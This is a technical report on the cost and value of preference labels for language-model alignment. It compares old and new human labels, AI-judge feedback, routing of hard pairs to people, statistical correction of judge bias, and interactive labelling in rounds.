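These gains required no new labels, but the weights probably account for only a small part of them. To keep a few labels from dominating, Ackermann and colleagues raised every weight to the power 0.001, which reduces a weight of 13.2 to 1.003. They also measured the KL penalty from the latest policy instead of the original one. In a single-seed comparison on summaries, standard PPO had a win rate of 59.6%, changing only the KL penalty raised this to 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%. About two-thirds of the improvement came without reweighting.

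The method also requires the probability of each old answer under the model that generated it. A lab that may want to reweight its labels later should store these probabilities with the labels. Public datasets with answers from many models often lack them.

Two other approaches need no new human labels. Reward Learning on Policy retrains the reward model on the policy's current answers, using synthetic labels. In the same Pythia 1B summarisation tests, it averaged 57.1%, below standard PPO, and its results varied widely between runs. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) adapts the reward model to the current policy's answers throughout training, and reports faster training and better generalisation on a safety test.

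### New labels on old answers

Relabelling an old pair corrects a changed standard or a careless choice, but the answers stay the same. Zhang, Chaudhari and da Silva (2026), in *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback*, separate these two sources of error. They study a lab with a fixed set of recorded behaviour and a limited budget for labelling it. Their bound on how far the trained policy falls short of the best one has the form

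shortfall ≤ F + c · √(average of u²)

Here u is the reward model's uncertainty, averaged over the situations the best policy would encounter, and c is a factor that changes only slowly with the number of labels. New labels reduce u but not F, which depends only on the recorded behaviour.

The proof covers numerical rewards in sequential tasks with a linear structure, so it applies to preference labels only by analogy. It also gives an upper bound, so the true shortfall could be smaller than F. Still, the autumn example works the same way, because careful relabelling of the old copies of C can expose the invented study but cannot add the missing answer D.

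Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, tested the effect of changing where the answers came from while keeping the judging standard fixed. The same AI judge relabelled old UltraFeedback pairs, which came from a range of other models, and labelled new pairs from the model in training. The researchers then ran DPO on each set. The table gives length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2, an AI-judged test of general instructions.

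| Model | Before training | Old answers, relabelled | The model's own new answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 24.6% | 27.7% | 34.0% |
| Zephyr 7B | 8.1% | 20.8% | 13.7% |
| Phi-2 2.7B | 5.8% | 6.0% | 4.2% |

New answers were three times as useful as old ones for Llama-3, but less than half as useful for Zephyr. Sun and colleagues' explanation is that a weaker model benefits first from varied answers it could not yet write itself, and later from high-quality answers close to its own. Consistent with this, after Zephyr had trained on the old pairs, another round on them added 3.0 points, while a round on new answers added 12.5.

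Having people relabel old pairs costs as much per pair as having them label new ones, apart from the small cost of sampling new answers. It makes sense mainly when the old answers are better or more varied than the current model's. If an AI judge's judgements are good enough, it could do the relabelling instead, at about $100 for 10,000 pairs at the price Banerjee and colleagues measured.

The policy in training should not be its own judge. *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators* (2026) studied image generators that judge their own output. As training changed the policy, a frozen judge's correlation with an outside panel fell from 0.76 to 0.18. Retraining the judge on current images with its own labels raised the correlation only briefly. It peaked at 0.50 following the first update, but the peak following the fourth was 0.19.

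### Mixing old and new pairs

Training on a mixture of old and new pairs can work better than training on either alone. *SIMPLEMIX* (Li and Khashabi, 2025) trained models with DPO on old pairs, on new pairs from the model itself, or on an equal mixture, with the same total number of pairs each time. A 27-billion-parameter reward model served as the judge. The Tulu-3 8B model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 8.5% to 14.2% with old pairs, 15.2% with new pairs and 20.6% with the mixture. The mixture's advantage was smaller for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which won 27.9% with old pairs, 27.3% with new pairs and 29.4% with the mixture.

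If human labels behaved the same way, a lab that already owned 30,000 suitable pairs would do better to buy 30,000 new labels than 60,000, and would save $39,000.

The best source also depended on the task. For Llama-3.1, new pairs beat old ones by 5.7 points on mathematics and 7.0 on coding. Old pairs did better by 2.9 points on creative writing and 3.3 on personal recommendations, the open-ended tasks for which labs most need preference labels.

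Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Hybrid Preference Optimization for Alignment*, give a theoretical account of what old pairs contribute. Their algorithm labels a new pair at each step, adds a sample of old pairs, and updates the policy with the DPO loss and a term that encourages it to try different answers. Suppose rewards depend linearly on d features of an answer, and the old pairs give too little information about d_hyb of them. With T new labels, the shortfall is at most proportional to

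√(d · d_hyb / T)

up to logarithmic factors. Without old pairs, the shortfall on the hardest problems is at least proportional to √(d² / T). If d is 100 and the old pairs cover 80 features well, the lab needs roughly a fifth as many new labels for the same guarantee.

*Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (Xiong, Dong and colleagues, 2023) analysed a mix of old and new data, but Bose and colleagues note that its result required the old data to cover the best policy. Their own result does not need this coverage, because even poor answers can provide information about useful features. It does assume that old and new labels follow the same preferences, so a lab should check whether the labelling instructions have changed before reusing old labels.

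In a simulation with 500 possible answers and 100 features, methods that trained only on 500 old pairs did poorly. The hybrid algorithm used the same pairs and came closer to the best policy than all the alternatives, even when its old pairs counted towards the total number of labels. It was not tested on a language model.

### Pricing an old dataset

A lab can estimate how many new labels its old dataset replaces by training reward models on increasing numbers of new labels, then adding the old ones, and measuring each model's accuracy on current answers. Suppose accuracy is 61% with 2,500 new labels, 64% with 5,000 and 67% with 10,000. If adding 50,000 old labels to the 10,000 new ones raises accuracy to 70%, the old labels have had the same effect as another doubling of new labels. They are worth about 10,000 new labels, or $13,000, a fifth of what 50,000 new labels would cost today.

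Detecting a three-point difference in accuracy requires a test set of about 2,000 pairs, which costs $2,600, so the test is worthwhile only for a large dataset. If the old labels lower accuracy, the lab should leave them out or relabel them. The estimate applies only to the current policy, so the lab has to repeat the test after the policy changes substantially.

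## When AI feedback can replace human labels

An AI judge can label the current policy's answers for a cent or two per pair, so a lab that uses one has less need for old data. Whether its labels can replace human labels depends on how good a policy they produce and on how many of the judge's mistakes are systematic, since adding more labels averages out only random mistakes.

### The same pairs with different labels

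*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) made an early direct comparison of AI and human labels. The team had a large language model, PaLM 2 L, label answer pairs from public datasets that already had human labels. The order of the answers often affects such models' labels, so the team showed each pair in both orders and averaged the results. They trained one reward model on each set of labels and a policy against each reward model. People then judged the policies' answers.

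| Task and measure | Starting model | Human labels | AI labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, win rate over starting model | – | 73% | 71% |
| Helpful dialogue, win rate over starting model | – | 64% | 63% |
| Harmless dialogue, share of harmless answers | 64% | 76% | 88% |

The differences on the first two tasks were within the noise. When people compared the two policies directly, the one trained on AI labels won 50% of the time on summaries and 52% on helpful dialogue. Lee and colleagues estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones. Training on both kinds of label was no better than training on human labels alone.

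The judge was much larger than the policy, so it was assessing a weaker model's answers. When a model the same size as the policy did the labelling, people still preferred the resulting summaries over those from the starting model 68% of the time. The win rate was 74% when this smaller judge scored answers directly during reinforcement learning, without a reward model. Direct scoring also avoids the problem of a reward model going out of date as the policy changes, but the policy can still learn to exploit the judge's errors.

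### The same budget with different data

Lee and colleagues used equal numbers of labels, whereas Banerjee and colleagues spent equal sums, which is closer to the choice a lab faces. They trained Olmo-3-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B on helpfulness and on summarisation. They first trained each model to imitate the preferred answers, then ran DPO on the pairs. An AI judge, gpt-oss-20b, compared each trained model's answers to 2,048 test prompts with the answers people preferred in the test data.

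The human data came from existing datasets, which the team priced at $1.30 per pair. Language models wrote the prompts, answers and labels in the synthetic data. The team tested both sources at five budgets from $100 to $1,000, and also tested human data at $13,000.

| Budget | Human pairs | Synthetic pairs, helpfulness | Synthetic pairs, summarisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 76 | 9,800 | 5,200 |
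| $400 | 307 | 39,200 | 20,600 |
| $1,000 | 769 | 98,000 | 51,500 |
| $13,000 | 10,000 | not tested | not tested |

Most of the improvement from synthetic data came within a few hundred dollars, and then the gains levelled off. At the $1,000 tier, Olmo's win rate on helpfulness fell from 87.6% to 79.4%, and the share of its answers that ended mid-sentence rose from 5.5% to 17.5%. A lab can measure that share without a judge, and a sharp rise is a good reason to run a full evaluation.

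At budgets up to $1,000, no human source beat synthetic data, and the best human helpfulness dataset, HelpSteer3, left the models close to where they started. At $13,000, HelpSteer3 beat the best synthetic result for Llama and Qwen, but not for Olmo. The team tested no budgets between $1,000 and $13,000 on helpfulness, so the crossover could lie anywhere in that range.

On summarisation, human data never matched synthetic data. Qwen's win rate fell from 41% before training to 20% with 230 human pairs, and took about 6,000 pairs to recover. It reached 53% with 12,000 pairs, which cost $15,600, but this was still well below the synthetic peak. Price does not fully explain this result, because 10,000 human pairs did not match a level that models had mostly reached with about 5,000 synthetic pairs.

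Banerjee and colleagues also split $13,000 between the two sources, with 95 to 99% of the money going to human data. With 95% spent on human helpfulness data, a model trained on 9,500 human pairs and almost 64,000 synthetic ones. No mixture had a higher average win rate than the better of the two sources alone. Llama's summaries won 52 to 56% of comparisons with mixed data, 59% with human data and 72% with synthetic data. The comparison slightly favors the single sources, because the team chose each one's best tier after seeing the results. The mixtures also did not direct human labels to the pairs that were hard for the AI judge.

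### Which way the comparison leans

On summarisation, the final judge's instructions closely matched those of the model that had labelled the synthetic pairs. Both prompts began with the same question and listed coverage, accuracy and coherence as criteria. Models trained on synthetic labels were therefore scored on criteria similar to those they had been trained on, which favours synthetic data. The judge was also told to mark down long or repetitive summaries. Models trained on synthetic data wrote 92 tokens on average and those trained on human data 213, so brevity may have helped as well. Brevity can't be the whole explanation, because models trained on mixtures wrote only 37 tokens and did worse.

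The team compared the judge with people on only 50 comparisons per task, a sample small enough to hide a bias in either direction. Both people were co-authors who followed the judge's own instructions, so the check could not reveal a fault in those instructions. This limitation also favours synthetic data. Random mistakes by the judge would have narrowed the gaps between models, so only a consistent bias could have created a false gap.

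The human price is an estimate from 2022 costs, but a different price would hardly change the result. A lab would need more than 769 human pairs, and perhaps as many as 10,000, to match $400 of synthetic helpfulness data, so human labels would have to cost less than 52 cents each, and possibly as little as 4 cents, to break even. Vendor margins and discarded labels would raise the human price, so in this respect the study's estimate probably understates the advantage of synthetic data.

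Model size could bias the result either way. An 8-billion-parameter model wrote the synthetic answers, and using stronger models to write and judge answers might raise the level at which synthetic data stops helping. But the trained models were equally small, and a lab whose policy already writes better answers than the synthetic ones may gain much less from them.

The human data was at a larger disadvantage. Apart from HelpSteer3, which dates from 2025, the datasets were at least four years old, and none contained answers from the models in training. One of them, SHP, inferred preferences from votes on Reddit comments, and training on it left every model scoring below its starting point. The synthetic answers did not come from the trained models either, but a more recent model wrote them. The team also matched the synthetic conversations to the length and structure of the dataset used for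 the helpfulness test. All of this favours the synthetic data, especially because training began by imitating the preferred answers.

The finding that synthetic data works better on budgets below $1,000 is fairly secure, because a model learns very little from a few hundred human-labelled pairs. The summarisation gap is much weaker evidence against human labels. Lee and colleagues used the same collection of human-labelled summaries and changed only the labels, and people judged the results from human and AI labels to be equally good. The gap that Banerjee and colleagues found therefore probably comes from the old answers or the judge's instructions. A lab that buys human labels on its own model's answers should expect better results than these.

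### Sending selected pairs to people

A lab can also let the AI judge label most pairs and pay people for the ones it is likely to get wrong. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, find those pairs with a reward model:

- GPT-4o labels every pair, and the lab trains a reward model on its labels.
- For each pair, the lab subtracts the reward-model score of the rejected answer from that of the chosen one. A large positive gap means that the label fits the general pattern of GPT-4o's choices.
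- The method reverses the labels with the most negative gaps automatically. People label some of the other pairs with low or negative gaps.
- The lab retrains the reward model on the human labels, each repeated four times, and on the AI labels with large gaps. It then repeats the process.

The team ran this process on a quarter of each dataset and used the final reward model to label the rest. People labelled 6% of the pairs in Anthropic's helpful and harmless dataset and 7% of those in the TL;DR summarisation dataset. For the Anthropic data, that is about 9,700 labels, or $12,600 at $1.30 each, compared with $209,000 for the whole dataset. Accuracy on test pairs rose from 74.7% to 89.6% on the Anthropic data and from 78.8% to 88.0% on the TL;DR data.

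The team then trained a 3-billion-parameter model with DPO on each set of labels. Claude 3.5 Sonnet compared each trained model's answers with those of the same model before DPO.

| Labels used for DPO | Anthropic dialogue, win rate | TL;DR summaries, win rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, plus people on random pairs | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o, plus people on selected pairs | 58.1% | 62.3% |
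| People on every pair | 55.7% | 60.2% |

Selecting which pairs humans labeled helped far more than adding the same number of human labels at random. Removing doubtful AI labels also helped. In a test that started from a weaker judge's labels, five rounds of the full method raised accuracy from 75.0% to 87.7%. When the team neither repeated the human labels nor removed the doubtful AI ones, accuracy reached only 75.8%. Banerjee and colleagues kept every synthetic label, which may also help explain why their mixtures did poorly.

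These savings are probably too optimistic. Before the experiment, Xu and colleagues trained a reward model on the original human labels and reversed those that conflicted with its predictions, which were 25% of the Anthropic labels and 20% of the summary labels. They then treated the revised labels as the true human preferences. As a result, the "human" labels in the experiment never contradicted what a reward model could learn, even on hard pairs, where real raters disagree most. DPO on the original Anthropic labels had a win rate of only 51.0%, so reversing labels accounts for nearly five points of the fully human result.

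The method can also miss errors that the AI judge makes consistently. If GPT-4o always preferred the autumn answer with the invented study, the reward model would learn that preference strongly and give those pairs large positive gaps, so the lab would keep their labels without human review. Xu and colleagues do have people check a sample of the high-gap labels, but the sample is less than 0.1% of the data, or at most about 160 pairs in the Anthropic set. That is enough to notice that the judge has misunderstood the task, but not to find a mistake that affects a few percent of pairs.

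Human labels can also improve AI labels. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used people and language models to clean up public preference data. Filtering the data with language models alone raised a reward model's average benchmark score by 0.1 points, which could be noise, while human curation raised it by 2.3. Adding similar human-labelled pairs to the language model's prompt as examples gave a score 0.9 points higher than unaided AI labels did. The team chose what to label next by looking for pairs that resembled those the reward model had got wrong.

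Human annotators also did better with help. Their labels improved the reward model by 0.4 points when they saw only the conversation and the two answers, and by 3.2 points when they also had detailed guidelines, search engines, code execution and AI assistants. A lab that pays for human labels but gives annotators no way to check facts may get labels little better than an AI judge's.

A small human sample can also train a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations and labels the remaining pairs. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) compared this approach, using 500 human labels, with a baseline that used 50,000 original labels. Four annotators preferred the model trained on the probe's labels in one of the three set-ups they judged, a 3-billion-parameter Llama trained with IPO, a relative of DPO. They made only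 250 comparisons, so the result justifies trying the method on a new task but not depending on it.

### Correcting a biased judge

Routing tries to fix individual labels. If the lab only needs an average, such as how often a new policy beats the old one, it can leave the individual errors alone and subtract the judge's average bias. The standard method is prediction-powered inference. The judge labels a large number of pairs, N, and people and the judge both label a separate random sample of n pairs. The estimate is

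corrected win rate = judge's average on the N pairs + average of (human label − judge's label) on the n pairs

where a label is 1 if the new policy wins and 0 if it loses. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves that this estimate is unbiased at any sample size.

Suppose the AI judge favours long answers and the new policy writes longer ones. The judge picks the new policy in 62% of 10,000 comparisons. On another 500 pairs, which people also label, the judge picks the new policy 63% of the time and people pick it 54% of the time. The judge overstates the win rate by 9 points, so the corrected figure is 62 − 9 = 53%.

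The precision depends on how often the judge and people disagree:

variance = Var(judge) / N + Var(judge − human) / n

In the example, among the 500 pairs labeled by people, the judge picks the new policy in 75 where people prefer the old one, and the old policy in 30 where people prefer the new one. The corrected estimate has a standard error of 2.1 points, hardly better than the 2.2 points from using the 500 human labels alone. A weighted average of the two estimates has a lower standard error, and the best weight on the corrected estimate here is 0.57.

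| Estimate | Win rate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 62% | 0.5 points |
| People alone | 54% | 2.2 points |
| Corrected | 53% | 2.1 points |
| Weighted average | 53.4% | 1.8 points |

The judge's own figure is the most misleading, although it looks the most precise. The weighted average is as precise as an estimate from 737 human labels. The lab saves about $310 on human labels and spends about $105 on AI labels.

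*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) tested the correction in about 3.7 million simulated trials with no real difference to find. Tests on uncorrected judge scores produced false positives, while corrected tests kept the false positive rate near its intended level. The correction can fail when human labels are very scarce, so the paper's software requires at least 15. With 15 labels, the standard error in the example would exceed ten points, so a lab needs many more to detect a realistic improvement.

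The sample of human labels used to correct the judge's bias has to be random. A routing method selects the pairs on which the judge does worst, so using them would exaggerate its bias. *Metric Match* (2026) notes that methods for choosing which texts people label usually target uncertain cases, whereas bias correction usually relies on a random subset. A lab that wants to use routed pairs for bias correction too can record each pair's chance of selection and give more weight to pairs that were unlikely to be chosen. *Labels or Preferences?* (2026) develops a method of this general kind that designs the sampling rule and the estimator together under a fixed budget.

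The same correction works for training. The lab computes the reward model's loss on all the AI labels, then adds the loss with human labels minus the loss with AI labels on the shared sample. But a reward model learns many features, and the sample has to be large enough to measure the judge's bias on each one. Five hundred labels can correct a general preference for length, but if the invented study appears in 4% of pairs, the sample contains only about 20 such pairs, which may be too few to correct the judge's bias toward it.

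### The factor-of-two limit

A better judge makes each human label go further, but Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that the gain has a ceiling. They study any task in which an answer scores 1 or 0. Let ρ be the correlation between the judge's scores and the true ones. However many AI labels the lab buys, no unbiased method can make n human labels worth more than

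n / (1 − ρ²)

and the weighted estimate above reaches this limit as N grows. When the judge agrees with the truth no more often than the evaluated model scores 1, and at least half the time, ρ² is at most 0.5. The judge can then at most double the value of the human labels.

Suppose a model answers 90% of questions correctly, and a judge grades 90% of those answers correctly. In the most useful case, the judge catches every wrong answer (10% of the total) and its only errors are correct answers that it marks wrong (another 10%). Only half of the answers it flags are then real failures, and people still have to check answers to measure that share. Here ρ² is 0.44, and each human label counts as much as 1.8 labels would without the judge.

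The limit is higher if the judge is stronger than the model it evaluates. Dorner and colleagues prove that a judge making ε times as many errors as the evaluated model can multiply the value of human labels by at most 2/ε, so a judge with half as many errors could at most quadruple it. In their tests on multiple-choice questions, yes-or-no verdicts more than doubled that value only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama-2-7B. Using the judge's stated probabilities helped a little, raising the gain to slightly more than double for one other model.

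Comparisons between closely matched policies often don't meet the theorem's condition, because each policy wins about half the time and a decent judge agrees with people more often than that. But the formula with ρ still applies. If wins are evenly split and the judge errs equally often in both directions, ρ equals 2a − 1, where a is the rate at which the judge agrees with people.

| Agreement between judge and people | Most that one human label can be worth |
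|---|---|
| 70% | 1.2 |
| 80% | 1.6 |
| 85% | 2.0 |
| 90% | 2.8 |
| 95% | 5.3 |

Dorner and colleagues found gains that approached but never reached a factor of two on MT-Bench, a chatbot test on which GPT-4 agreed with experts about 85% of the time.

Inconsistent raters further limit how much AI feedback can add to human labels. When two people agree 63% of the time, even a judge that always picked the better answer would match a given person's label only about 75% of the time. With that judge's help, each human label would be worth at most 1.35 human labels used alone.

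The theorem applies to unbiased measurement, not to training. The results at small budgets suggest that a lab may get a better policy from 40,000 slightly biased labels than from 300 unbiased ones. But a cheap judge will not replace most of the human labels the lab needs to measure whether the policy has improved.

### Mistakes that judges share

A judge that usually agrees with people can still have a large bias. Dorner and colleagues show that a judge with 85% agreement can score a model up to 15 points too high or too low. It can also rank better models below worse ones. Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly. One new model gets the same 80 right plus 5 more, and another gets the same 80 plus 10 more. Marked against the judge's answers, the first scores 95 and the second 90, because each question that a model gets right and the judge gets wrong counts as an error.

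*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that LLM judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, because judge and model often gave the same wrong answer. The overrating was strongest for models from the judge's own provider.

Adding judges helps less than their number suggests. If the errors of k judges have an average correlation of c, the panel carries about as much information as

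k / (1 + (k − 1)c)

independent judges. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured a correlation of 0.21 among ten judges, which makes them worth about 3.5. At that correlation, even an unlimited panel would be worth fewer than five. The correlation was higher among the most accurate frontier judges, including those from different companies. In up to 28% of comparisons between systems, a test that ignored the shared errors found a significant winner when a test that allowed for them did not.

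*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found a correlation of 0.39 between the errors of nine AI judges, so together they gave as much information as 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened on less than one item. A lab that treats a unanimous vote as proof would accept all 51 wrong labels.

Shared errors also limit the value of passing hard cases to a better judge. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) proposes using a cheap reward model for most answers and a stronger, more expensive judge when the reward model is uncertain. This can help if the reward model struggles with unfamiliar answers, which strong judges handle better. But *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared general language models with cheaper, specialised judging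 models and found that the language models repeated nearly all of one specialised model's confident errors, even with high reasoning effort, so passing items from one kind of judge to the other gained little.

### Which tasks need people

AI can be the main source of preference labels for summaries and everyday questions when the judge is clearly stronger than the policy. AI labels also suit tasks with explicit rules, such as avoiding harmful answers. Lee and colleagues found that they worked better than human labels for that task. A lab with less than about $1,000 to spend has little reason to buy human labels for training on these kinds of tasks, but it still needs some to check the judge.

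AI labels are unsafe as the only source when the policy is about as capable as the judge, because the judge will mark down some real improvements. They are also unsafe for specialist decisions that depend on experience. *EuroExec* (2026) found that frontier models fell short of expert judgement on the kinds of decisions European executives make, and that an AI judge showed the biases already known from other tasks. The study tested only one AI judge, so others may do better.

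AI feedback is risky for factual claims that the judge can't check, because every judge on a panel may accept the same invented citation. A judge with a search engine could look up the citation, as Liu and colleagues had their annotators do.

Tools do not help an AI judge when users differ in taste. If 70% of users prefer short answers and 30% prefer detailed ones, a judge that takes the majority of 32 votes will choose the short answer almost every time, even if its individual votes also split 70:30. The lab can learn what the minority wants only from labels given by a varied group of people.

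## Why labels on the current model's outputs can be worth more

A lab with money for 10,000 labels can spend it all on the reference policy's answers, or it can buy the labels in several rounds, at about the same price per label, and retrain the policy between rounds. The second approach, interactive labelling, can reach a given accuracy with far fewer labels, because the reference policy's poor coverage no longer limits later rounds. But the proofs require a minimum number of labels in each round, and no schedule helps much if the starting model almost never gives a good answer.

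### New samples and new labels

Each round supplies both new answers from the current policy and people's judgements of those answers. The answers are useful even without the judgements. Song and colleagues show why with an example in which the reference policy gives two answers but never a third.

The DPO loss on pairs of the first two answers depends only on the ratio of their probabilities. If training lowers both by the same factor, the loss doesn't change, and the lost probability goes to the third answer, which nobody has labelled. With β = 0.1, underestimating both scores by just 0.01 moves 9.5% of the probability to that answer. The KL divergence is then infinite, but you can't detect this from the stored pairs.

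Reinforcement learning avoids this problem because it samples from the policy during training, so the third answer would appear among the samples and incur the KL penalty. Song and colleagues prove that DPO on fixed data needs labels that cover every possible policy. Reinforcement learning needs them to cover only policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference policy, if the reward model's scores are bounded. This limit is twice the largest score divided by β. For scores up to 1 and β = 0.1, it is 20 nats, so the weaker condition can still be hard to meet.

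They also tested a version of DPO that samples unlabelled answers from the current policy and uses them to enforce the KL penalty. On summaries by a 2.8-billion-parameter model, the win rate rose from 44.4% to 50.5%, and the KL divergence fell from 69 to 49 nats. Part of the benefit of working with current answers therefore requires extra compute but no new labels.

But unlabelled samples can't correct a wrong score. If the reward model overrates the answer with the invented study, sampling that answer more often won't reveal the mistake. Xiong and colleagues argue that no finite dataset can cover the whole space of prompts and answers, and they cite KL divergences above 25 nats in Anthropic's early RLHF work. Best-of-N sampling would need about 200 billion answers per prompt to reach 25 nats.

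They prove that a lab can do without good initial coverage if it explores. In each round, one policy gives the best answers it can, and a second gives answers whose scores, compared with the first policy's, are as uncertain as possible. The second policy may move away from the first only as far as the expected information justifies. If rewards depend linearly on d features, the method needs on the order of d²/ε² labels to come within ε of the best value of the penalised objective. It also needs about d log d rounds, which for 100 features is roughly 650, or more than 12 years at one batch a week.

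### What coverage means for features

Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, show that much simpler interactive labelling also works. They analyse DPO in rounds, with no special effort to explore. Their policies have the linear softmax form

π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp(θ · φ(x, y))

where φ lists d features of an answer and θ gives each feature a weight. The target θ* is the set of weights that maximises the usual KL-penalised reward. The error is the distance between the learned weights and θ*, not a loss of reward or win rate. An error of 0.1 means that the odds of one answer against another are off by at most 22%.

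A label gives information about a feature only if the two answers differ in it. The coverage constant C is therefore the smallest number such that, for every combination of features, the variance under the target policy is at most C times the variance under the policy that supplies the answers. This C can be much smaller than the ratio of answer probabilities used earlier to measure coverage.

Suppose the only feature is whether an answer contains an analogy. The starting model uses an analogy in 1% of its answers, and the target policy would use an analogy in half of its answers.

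| Share of answers with an analogy | Distance from the target weight | Pairs per 1,000 that differ | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (starting model) | 4.6 | 20 | 25 |
| 10% | 2.2 | 180 | 2.8 |
| 30% | 0.8 | 420 | 1.2 |
| 50% (target) | 0 | 500 | 1 |

If the lab buys 3,000 labels on the starting model's answers, about 60 of them compare an answer that has an analogy with one that doesn't. Suppose the lab instead buys 1,000 labels at a time on the current model's answers, and training on the first batch raises the share of answers with an analogy to 10%, and training on the second raises it to 30%. The three batches then contain 20, 180 and 420 such comparisons, for a total of 620. Both plans cost $3,900 at $1.30 per label, but the second yields about ten times as many labels that show whether raters prefer analogies.

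### The cost of staying with the starting model

Kim and colleagues prove a lower bound for any method that learns only from labels on the starting model's answers. In the worst case, the method's error is at least of order √(C/n), where C is the starting model's coverage constant and n is the number of labels. Guaranteeing an error of at most ε therefore takes at least on the order of C/ε² labels. The bound applies however the labels are analysed, including with pessimism, because it concerns the information the labels contain. If the answers came from another model, that model's coverage constant replaces C.

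The proof uses many targets that are all close to uniform and a starting model that makes some answers very rare. The lab can't tell the targets apart until it has labelled those rare answers often enough. Each gain in precision therefore takes C times as many labels as it would if the lab could sample from the target. A starting model with broader coverage would have a smaller C and need fewer extra labels.

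### How each round improves the next

In the interactive version, the lab samples a batch of n pairs from the current policy, has them labelled and runs DPO. It then samples the next batch from the new policy. Write r for the current policy's distance from the target and C(r) for the worst coverage constant of any policy within that distance. After one more round,

(new distance)² ≤ constant · C(r) / n

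At the start, C(r) is large, so the first batch has to be big enough to bring the policy closer to the target. Once the policy is closer, C(r) is smaller, and a batch of the same size produces a smaller error. In the analogy example, C falls from 25 to 2.8 after the first round. As long as the batches are large enough, each round shrinks the distance by at least a fixed factor until it reaches the limit set by the batch size. Near the target, C(r) is close to 1, and the starting model's poor coverage no longer affects precision.

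The number of rounds needed grows only with log(1/ε), where ε is the error in the weights. If poor coverage is the main reason so many labels are needed, interactive labelling takes on the order of C · log(1/ε) labels in total, compared with C/ε² for fixed data. At ε = 0.1, ignoring constant factors, interactive labelling needs about 2.3C labels and fixed data needs 100C.

The full expression is less favourable. The interactive total is the larger of

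R²/ε² and C · log(R/ε)

where R is the largest distance that θ* can have from the starting model. The first term is the price of precision, which the lab has to pay even with perfect coverage. In one of Kim and colleagues' worst-case constructions, C is roughly e^R. The table uses that value with ε = 0.1, again leaving out constants.

| R | C | Labels with fixed data | Labels with rounds | Ratio |
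|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 | 2,000 | 900 | 2 |
| 5 | 150 | 15,000 | 2,500 | 6 |
| 10 | 22,000 | 2.2 million | 100,000 | 22 |

Interactive labelling therefore saves the most when the target policy is far from the starting model. If the starting model already gives varied answers and needs only a small adjustment, the theory predicts a modest saving, which a lab would have to weigh against the delay of running several rounds.

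Kim and colleagues also show that the batches don't have to be the same size. If coverage improves fast enough as the policy approaches the target, the lab can start with a large batch, shrink the following ones and finish with another large batch for precision. The total number of labels is then on the order of C + R²/ε², without the logarithm.

### Conditions of the proof

The most important condition is the minimum batch size, which grows in proportion to C. The guarantee fails for smaller batches. Suppose the lab in the analogy example buys only 50 labels in the first round. There is a 37% chance that none of the pairs differs in the feature, in which case the lab learns nothing about analogies. If one pair differs and the labeller mislabels it, DPO makes analogies rarer, and the next batch is likely to contain even fewer useful pairs.

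The proof doesn't give a usable figure for this minimum. With ten features and an error that halves each round, the factors written out in the condition come to more than a million before multiplying by C. Such constants usually come from loose steps in a proof rather than real requirements, so a lab has to find a workable batch size by experiment.

The result also requires that people choose as the Bradley-Terry formula predicts, that some setting of θ reproduces the target policy exactly, and that the target policy's answers vary in every feature. If an AI judge supplies the labels, the policy converges to the judge's preferences.

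The analysis also keeps the original reference policy in the DPO loss in every round. Some interactive methods instead measure the KL penalty from the previous round's policy, which compounds the effect of the reward. With a fixed reward model and exact training, k rounds at a given β produce the same policy as one round at β/k. In the autumn example, two rounds at β = 1 would raise the share of answers citing the invented study from 20% to 70%.

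Kim and colleagues saw a mild form of this with REBEL, a method that updates the reference policy in this way. Its length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 peaked at 43.8% in the third round and fell to 42.9% by the fifth. A version that corrected for the earlier updates kept improving and reached 44.1%. Ackermann and colleagues got better results by updating the reference policy, but they also retrained the reward model at each stage, which may have limited the damage.

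In the same tests, DPO reached 45.4% after three rounds on the current model's answers, compared with 41.3% after three passes over fixed data. The interactive runs used new labels every round, so this result supports collecting fresh labels but doesn't measure how many labels this saves.

If a reward model supplies the difference in score between two answers instead of a binary label, the learner doesn't have to average out the randomness in individual choices. Kim and colleagues prove that the error then falls in proportion to 1/n instead of 1/√n, down to a floor set by the reward model's own error. This makes frequent rounds attractive with an automatic judge, but only to the extent that its scores are accurate.

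### A design that needs two rounds

A lab can avoid the dependence on C by choosing some of the answers deliberately. Kim and colleagues use G-optimal design, a method from the statistics of experiments that spreads the samples over the features so that the least certain prediction is as precise as possible. They draw half of each batch from this design and half from the current policy.

The first round gives a rough estimate of every feature's weight, including features that almost never appear in the starting model's answers. The policy trained on this estimate therefore already has good coverage. The second round uses that policy's answers to make the estimate precise where it matters for the target policy. Each round takes on the order of dR²/ε² labels, regardless of C. The error here gives more weight to features that vary under the target policy, so this label count is not directly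 comparable with the earlier ones.

With only one feature, half of the designed answers would use an analogy. A first batch of 1,000 pairs would then contain about 260 useful ones (250 from the design and 10 from the starting model) instead of 20. The lab can also prepare the designed half of both batches before training starts.

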